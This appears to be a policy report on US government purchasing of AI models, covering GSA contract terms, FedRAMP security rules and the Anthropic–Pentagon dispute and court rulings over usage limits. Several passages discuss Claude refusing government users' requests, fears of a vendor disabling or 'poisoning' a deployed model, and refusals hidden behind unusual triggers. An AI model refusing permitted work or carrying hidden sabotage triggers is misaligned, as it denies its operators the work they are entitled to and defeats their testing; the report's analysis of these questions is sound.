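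If an employee asks a model to summarize the asylum rules and it adds that they are cruel, few people would defend the addition. A summary of research on mortgage refusals that mentions racial differences is harder to judge, because officials may disagree about whether the mention is evidence or ideology. Corynne McSherry of EFF supported testing for bias but feared that officials could use the phrase to reject vendors whose content they disliked. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the shorter wording left less room for political pressure, but still some.

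The new suspension power makes this worry more serious. The June protections of notice and a chance to remedy the fault applied to termination, but the government can now suspend a model without waiting for any finding. This power lets an agency quickly switch off an inaccurate chatbot, but an agency could also use it to pressure a vendor over an answer about climate change. Requiring officials to record their reason for a suspension would reduce this danger and add little work.

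Tillipman had more direct influence on the definition of "government usage context". Records of how the government uses an LLM can reveal what it is doing, even without the text of any question. If one office suddenly sends 4,000 requests about a shipping company, a vendor's employee might guess that an investigation has begun. At GSA's listening session in July, she proposed asking whether information exists because the government used the system, whether it reveals how the government works, and whether several records together would reveal this. The final definition uses almost the same criteria. It helps protect the government's secrets from its suppliers, which is a legitimate aim, but it does not make the model easier to audit.

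The preference for American suppliers likewise concerns who might influence a model, and does little to ensure that anyone can check its results, because a supplier's nationality does not determine how much it discloses. GSA probably had to drop the outright ban, since modern software contains open-source components from many countries, and under the March wording one small foreign component could have disqualified a product.

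The comments are better evidence of who asked for each change than of who caused it. GSA received more than 75 comments in the summer, many making the same points, and the agency may have had its own doubts. Some companies also warned that they might sell to the government through channels other than GSA, which was a credible alternative. By early December, the clause had been in force for less than seven weeks, too short a time to tell whether any vendor had changed a model because of it.

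### Security rules and government editions

Vendors have changed their products more visibly for federal security rules. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which Congress wrote into law in 2022, sets requirements for cloud services that agencies use. Traditionally, a vendor documents its security measures, an independent assessor tests them, and an agency decides whether to authorise the service. Other agencies can then reuse the documents and test results. The baseline for systems of moderate sensitivity has 323 controls, including rules on who can log in, how the service encrypts data and what activity it records. After approval, the vendor must keep reporting on weaknesses.

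Companies built separate products to meet these and similar demands. Microsoft runs a cloud for American governments in dedicated data centres with screened staff. In January 2025 OpenAI announced ChatGPT Gov, which agencies could install in their own Microsoft cloud, including the government one, to meet their security obligations more easily. These products are better evidence that public customers changed a product than anything in the history of the GSA clause, because vendors sell them specifically to government and the security requirements predate the products.

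The changes mostly affect where the software runs and who can reach the data. A chatbot could pass every FedRAMP control and still misstate the income limit for a benefit. An assessor checks that a log exists and that nobody can tamper with it, but not that the recorded answer was correct. Some of the security features help with legal duties, since an agency that has to reconstruct a decision needs reliable logs. These features can also support an audit of the model, but somebody still has to carry it out.

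Anthropic changed the model's behaviour as well as its hosting for Claude Gov, which it announced in June 2025 for national security agencies. The company said these models refused less often when working with classified information and understood intelligence documents better. The changes made the product more useful to the customer but did not give anyone outside the company a better way to check the results.

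FedRAMP may have had more effect than the transparency forms partly because it has a definite pass mark and a vendor can spread the cost across agencies. If approval costs $1.5 million and 30 agencies use the service, that is $50,000 per agency. No vendor would spend that much to answer one city's questions. FedRAMP assessors can also inspect confidential material without publishing it, whereas vendors left many GovAI FactSheets thin for fear that competitors would read them. But a small company may be unable to pay for approval before it has any federal customers. A similar scheme for accuracy would be harder to design, because agencies agree on what a stolen password is but not on how many wrong answers a benefits chatbot may give.

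### Outside audits under a voluntary accord

AI companies have promised outside audits for December 2026 in a voluntary accord with the White House, but purchasing law does not require these audits. GSA's March draft gave agencies the right to run their own tests but did not require vendors to hire an auditor.

An auditor who examines a company's safety practices might ask whether it tests a model before release and who can stop the launch. Checking whether the model gives a veterans' office correct answers about pensions is a separate task. If a company abandons an audit it promised, an agency cannot treat this as a breach of contract unless the contract includes that promise.

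In March, GSA's list of material that agencies might request included existing documents on a system's risks and performance. If similar wording applies to an order, a contracting officer could ask for the parts of an auditor's report that cover the model the agency uses. The vendor could not claim that no such document exists, though it might refuse on grounds of confidentiality or trade secrecy.

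## Anthropic and the Pentagon: who controls a model the state has bought

GSA dropped the licence to use AI for any lawful purpose from its civilian clause, but the Pentagon insisted on a similar term in military contracts. Anthropic, which makes the LLM Claude, would accept the term only with two exceptions. In March 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. A federal court in California set aside one designation in August, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other in September.

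### The limits in Anthropic's terms

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to bring AI into the department's work. The department already used Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, through Anthropic's partner companies. The usage policy for this work was looser than the commercial one. It allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, for example, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

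Anthropic restricts the commercial version of Claude through contracts, software that can block requests, and training. In Claude Gov, the monitoring software gave each request a risk score but could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores. The two bans existed only in the contract. If an officer had used Claude to search Americans' records on a large scale, Anthropic would have had no direct way to notice.

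Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*, infers from Anthropic's announcement that Claude Gov could still refuse requests that contradicted its safety training. As with GSA's March licence, the contract term the Pentagon wanted would not by itself have ended such refusals.

### From negotiation to ultimatum

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove all its limits and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, instructed officials to write "any lawful use" into every departmental contract for AI services. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an under secretary, Emil Michael, exchanged draft wording from December until early March. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the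 department move to another vendor if they could not agree.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an Anthropic executive's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude and called the company's concerns understandable, but said other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Judge Rita Lin of the California court later counted these threats against the government because they implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential.

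Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Under that ban, a firm that used Claude for its customer-service chatbot could not be a defence contractor, as Lin pointed out in March in the *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*. The government's lawyers eventually conceded that no statute supported a ban that broad. They told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work outside the department, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

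Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March. Michael's memorandum had just described Anthropic as a hostile party, but the next morning he emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and said, "I think we are very close here."

### Who should set the limits of use

Hegseth held that the law should be the only limit on how the military uses a product it has bought. Voters elect the president and Congress, but not the directors of a software company. If every supplier could ban lawful uses, one might object to autonomous weapons and another to a particular war. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but argues that a vendor reserving control over lawful military uses leaves commanders uncertain about what they can rely on.

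As an example of that uncertainty, Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the bans. An officer with a few minutes to respond to incoming missiles cannot wait for a company to answer the phone. The department also said it did not intend to use Claude for either banned purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The bans would then have had little effect at first, but a war might change the department's plans.

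Anthropic agreed that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said it had never objected to a particular operation. It gave a different reason for each ban. It said Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people. Because that objection is about the product's reliability, better test results could change the answer.

Existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible, which was the reason for the surveillance ban. An agency might lawfully hold travel records, purchased location data and public social media posts on a million people. Its staff could never read them all, but an LLM could write a profile of each person, and every step might be legal. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had a similar worry about police searches in Hesse.

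Anthropic's expertise supports the weapons ban better than the surveillance ban, because a vendor knows more than a general about how its model fails but has no special knowledge of how much surveillance a democracy should accept. Anthropic did not need such knowledge to refuse, since a company can normally decline to sell on terms it dislikes. Both sides accepted that the Pentagon could buy from someone else, and they went to court over whether the government could do more than that.

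### Two definitions of a supply-chain risk

Congress passed the older law, section 3252 of title 10, because it feared suppliers might hide malicious code in military systems. The newer one, section 4713 of title 41, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, describes it as rarely used.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
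| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add a function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add a function or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| Court that reviewed it | Federal trial court in California | D.C. Circuit, which has exclusive jurisdiction |
| Result | Set aside on 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1 on 25 September 2026 |

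### Why the California court set one designation aside

Lin held that the older law is about covert acts, and Anthropic had stated its limits openly while negotiating. Insisting on a contract term, even stubbornly, does not make a vendor an adversary.

Hegseth had also skipped steps that Congress required. He had to consider less drastic measures and explain to congressional committees why they would not work, but his letters only asserted that none was available. The department's regulations call for the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, wrote it instead.

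The main danger Michael described in his four-page memorandum was that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic answered with evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, alter or shut down a version of Claude once the department has installed it. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before approving. The government then argued that the real danger was a "poisoned" future version, but conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other opaque model.

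That left the claim that the department could not trust Anthropic. Lin traced the distrust to the company's public criticism, because the memorandum included a complaint about the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". She concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. She also found that the government had violated procedural due process by giving Anthropic no chance to respond before the measures took effect, when the company could easily have corrected the mistake about remote access. Anthropic invoked the right to due process as a vendor, whereas people in Houston and Michigan had invoked it against agencies that relied on a vendor's software.

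The judgment does not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from ending a contract in the ordinary way. PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* reports that after Lin first suspended the measures in March, the administration removed the labels and took other steps that let employees and contractors keep using Claude. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. It weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

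### Why the D.C. Circuit upheld the other

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the older law's narrower definition. But the 2018 act covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function, and the majority held that this definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges had no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble.

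Anthropic argued that it could not manipulate a model it could no longer reach. The majority answered that Anthropic shapes what the model will do and refuse each time it trains a new version, and that a model that refuses a task denies the Pentagon that function. The Pentagon could avoid this by never updating Claude, but the court said the Pentagon could not use AI systems "trapped in amber". Under this reasoning, a vendor can manipulate a product by designing it to follow the vendor's own policy before the customer receives it.

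The court also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). In California, the government's lawyers had repeatedly cited refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. But the agency was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to resolve the problem.

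The Pentagon also relied on a conversation in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which media reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that this raised concern that the company might make its software stop working. Before the designation, Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use, and Lin found no sign that anyone had tried to prevent it. The majority gave more weight to the consequences if Hegseth was right. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern that overly constrained models might shut down and cause military operations to fail.

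The D.C. Circuit held that due process allowed the Pentagon to hear Anthropic after excluding it, because of the need to act quickly. The Pentagon had sent its supporting material on 19 March, Anthropic had replied, and Hegseth had refused on 3 June to reconsider, so the judges thought an earlier hearing would have made no difference. They rejected the free-speech claim because, in their view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions on AI regulation.

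The courts disagreed about motive even though both considered the same negotiations and largely the same memorandum, and the wording of the two laws does not explain the disagreement. The majority's view fits the fact that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years and lost its military work only when it rejected the term. The memorandum's complaints about the press fit Lin's view, as does the fact that the department had accepted the same limits for about two years without calling them a security risk. Lin's case also covered the president's government-wide ban and Hegseth's boycott, which are much harder to explain as a response to one contract term than the exclusion before the D.C. Circuit.

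### How much testing can settle

Lin regarded the department's tests of each new version as a safeguard, while Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. How far testing can reassure a military buyer depends partly on how many requests the testers try. Suppose a new version wrongly refuses one in every 2,000 legitimate requests of a certain kind. If testers try 500 such requests, the chance that they see no refusals is (1 − 1/2,000)^500, or about 78 per cent. If they try 6,000, it falls to about 5 per cent.

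A department that runs enough tests can therefore find most accidental refusals, but it is less likely to find one that a vendor has deliberately hidden behind an unusual trigger. Any vendor's model could contain a hidden refusal, which is an argument for testing all of them rather than singling out one. The Pentagon could reply that the risk is greater with a vendor that has publicly objected to certain missions on moral grounds. Lin saw no evidence that a vendor that objects openly would also sabotage secretly. The majority did not need that inference, because it thought openly training a model to refuse was enough.

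### Henderson's dissent and the petition for a rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson would have read the 2018 act more narrowly. The definition lists sabotage and the malicious addition of functions before manipulation, and she interpreted "manipulation" in light of those terms to cover only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. She thought Congress did not mean to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its own restrictions. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

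The majority's best textual argument is that the 2018 act says "any person" where the older law says "adversary". Henderson's best argument is that both laws list nearly the same hostile acts. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, sides with her and criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, objects that the ruling leaves contractors unsure what counts as a risk. Almost any supplier that updates its software "shapes" what the product does, so the power is now limited mostly by the Secretary's judgement.

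On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with Lin's ruling, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that the former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request. The petition was still pending in November. Morse (2026) writes in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

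A court victory might come too late to restore Anthropic's Pentagon business. The Pentagon's chief technology officer said in September that the department had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models and expected to move the rest by the end of that month (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

### What rival vendors accepted

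Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Hegseth's January instruction covered every AI contract, so OpenAI presumably had to accept "any lawful use" in some form. In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei wrote that OpenAI and the department had supposedly agreed on a "safety layer", which he dismissed as "safety theater".

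Amodei was describing a competitor that had just taken Anthropic's customer, so his description should be treated with caution. A safety layer could restrict the Pentagon more than Anthropic's bans, which existed only in a contract, if it actually blocked requests, or less if the department could have it changed on demand. Lin's order does not set out OpenAI's terms, and without them there is no way to tell whether OpenAI accepted what Anthropic refused or obtained similar limits by another method.

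Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity, and technology trade associations filed another. Contractors had begun to reconsider their use of Claude before Lin suspended the measures, and one partner replaced it with a competing model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. The risk of such losses gives other vendors a strong reason to drop a restriction before the Pentagon objects to it.

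### Control without inspection

The Pentagon wanted permission to use a product without the supplier's limits, whereas Houston's teachers and Civio wanted to know how a piece of software reached its results. Such permission gives the buyer more control but does not make a model auditable. A vendor that accepts "any lawful use" can still keep its test results secret. Anthropic's two bans did not prevent the department from testing Claude, and dropping them would not have given the department source code, training data or an explanation of any answer.

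The D.C. Circuit's reasoning also implies that a contract cannot give the buyer full control of an LLM. If the vendor's training determines what the next version will refuse, the Pentagon needs to test that version, keep the old one running in the meantime and have another supplier ready. It could already test new versions, since no version of Claude went into use on its systems without approval. Constantin reports that a presidential memorandum in June also requires vendors to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on. This rule directly addresses the fear of a mid-operation shutdown, and it applies whether or not a vendor has criticised the government.

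The surveillance ban protected people who were not parties to the contract. An American whose records an agency had fed into Claude could not have enforced Anthropic's terms and would probably never have learned of the breach. Those terms could not bind a rival's model either. A statute could give that person a right to enforce the ban and apply it to every vendor's model. It would also satisfy Hegseth's demand that the law set the limits and address Anthropic's complaint that the law is out of date. The German judges required Hesse to set its limits by statute.
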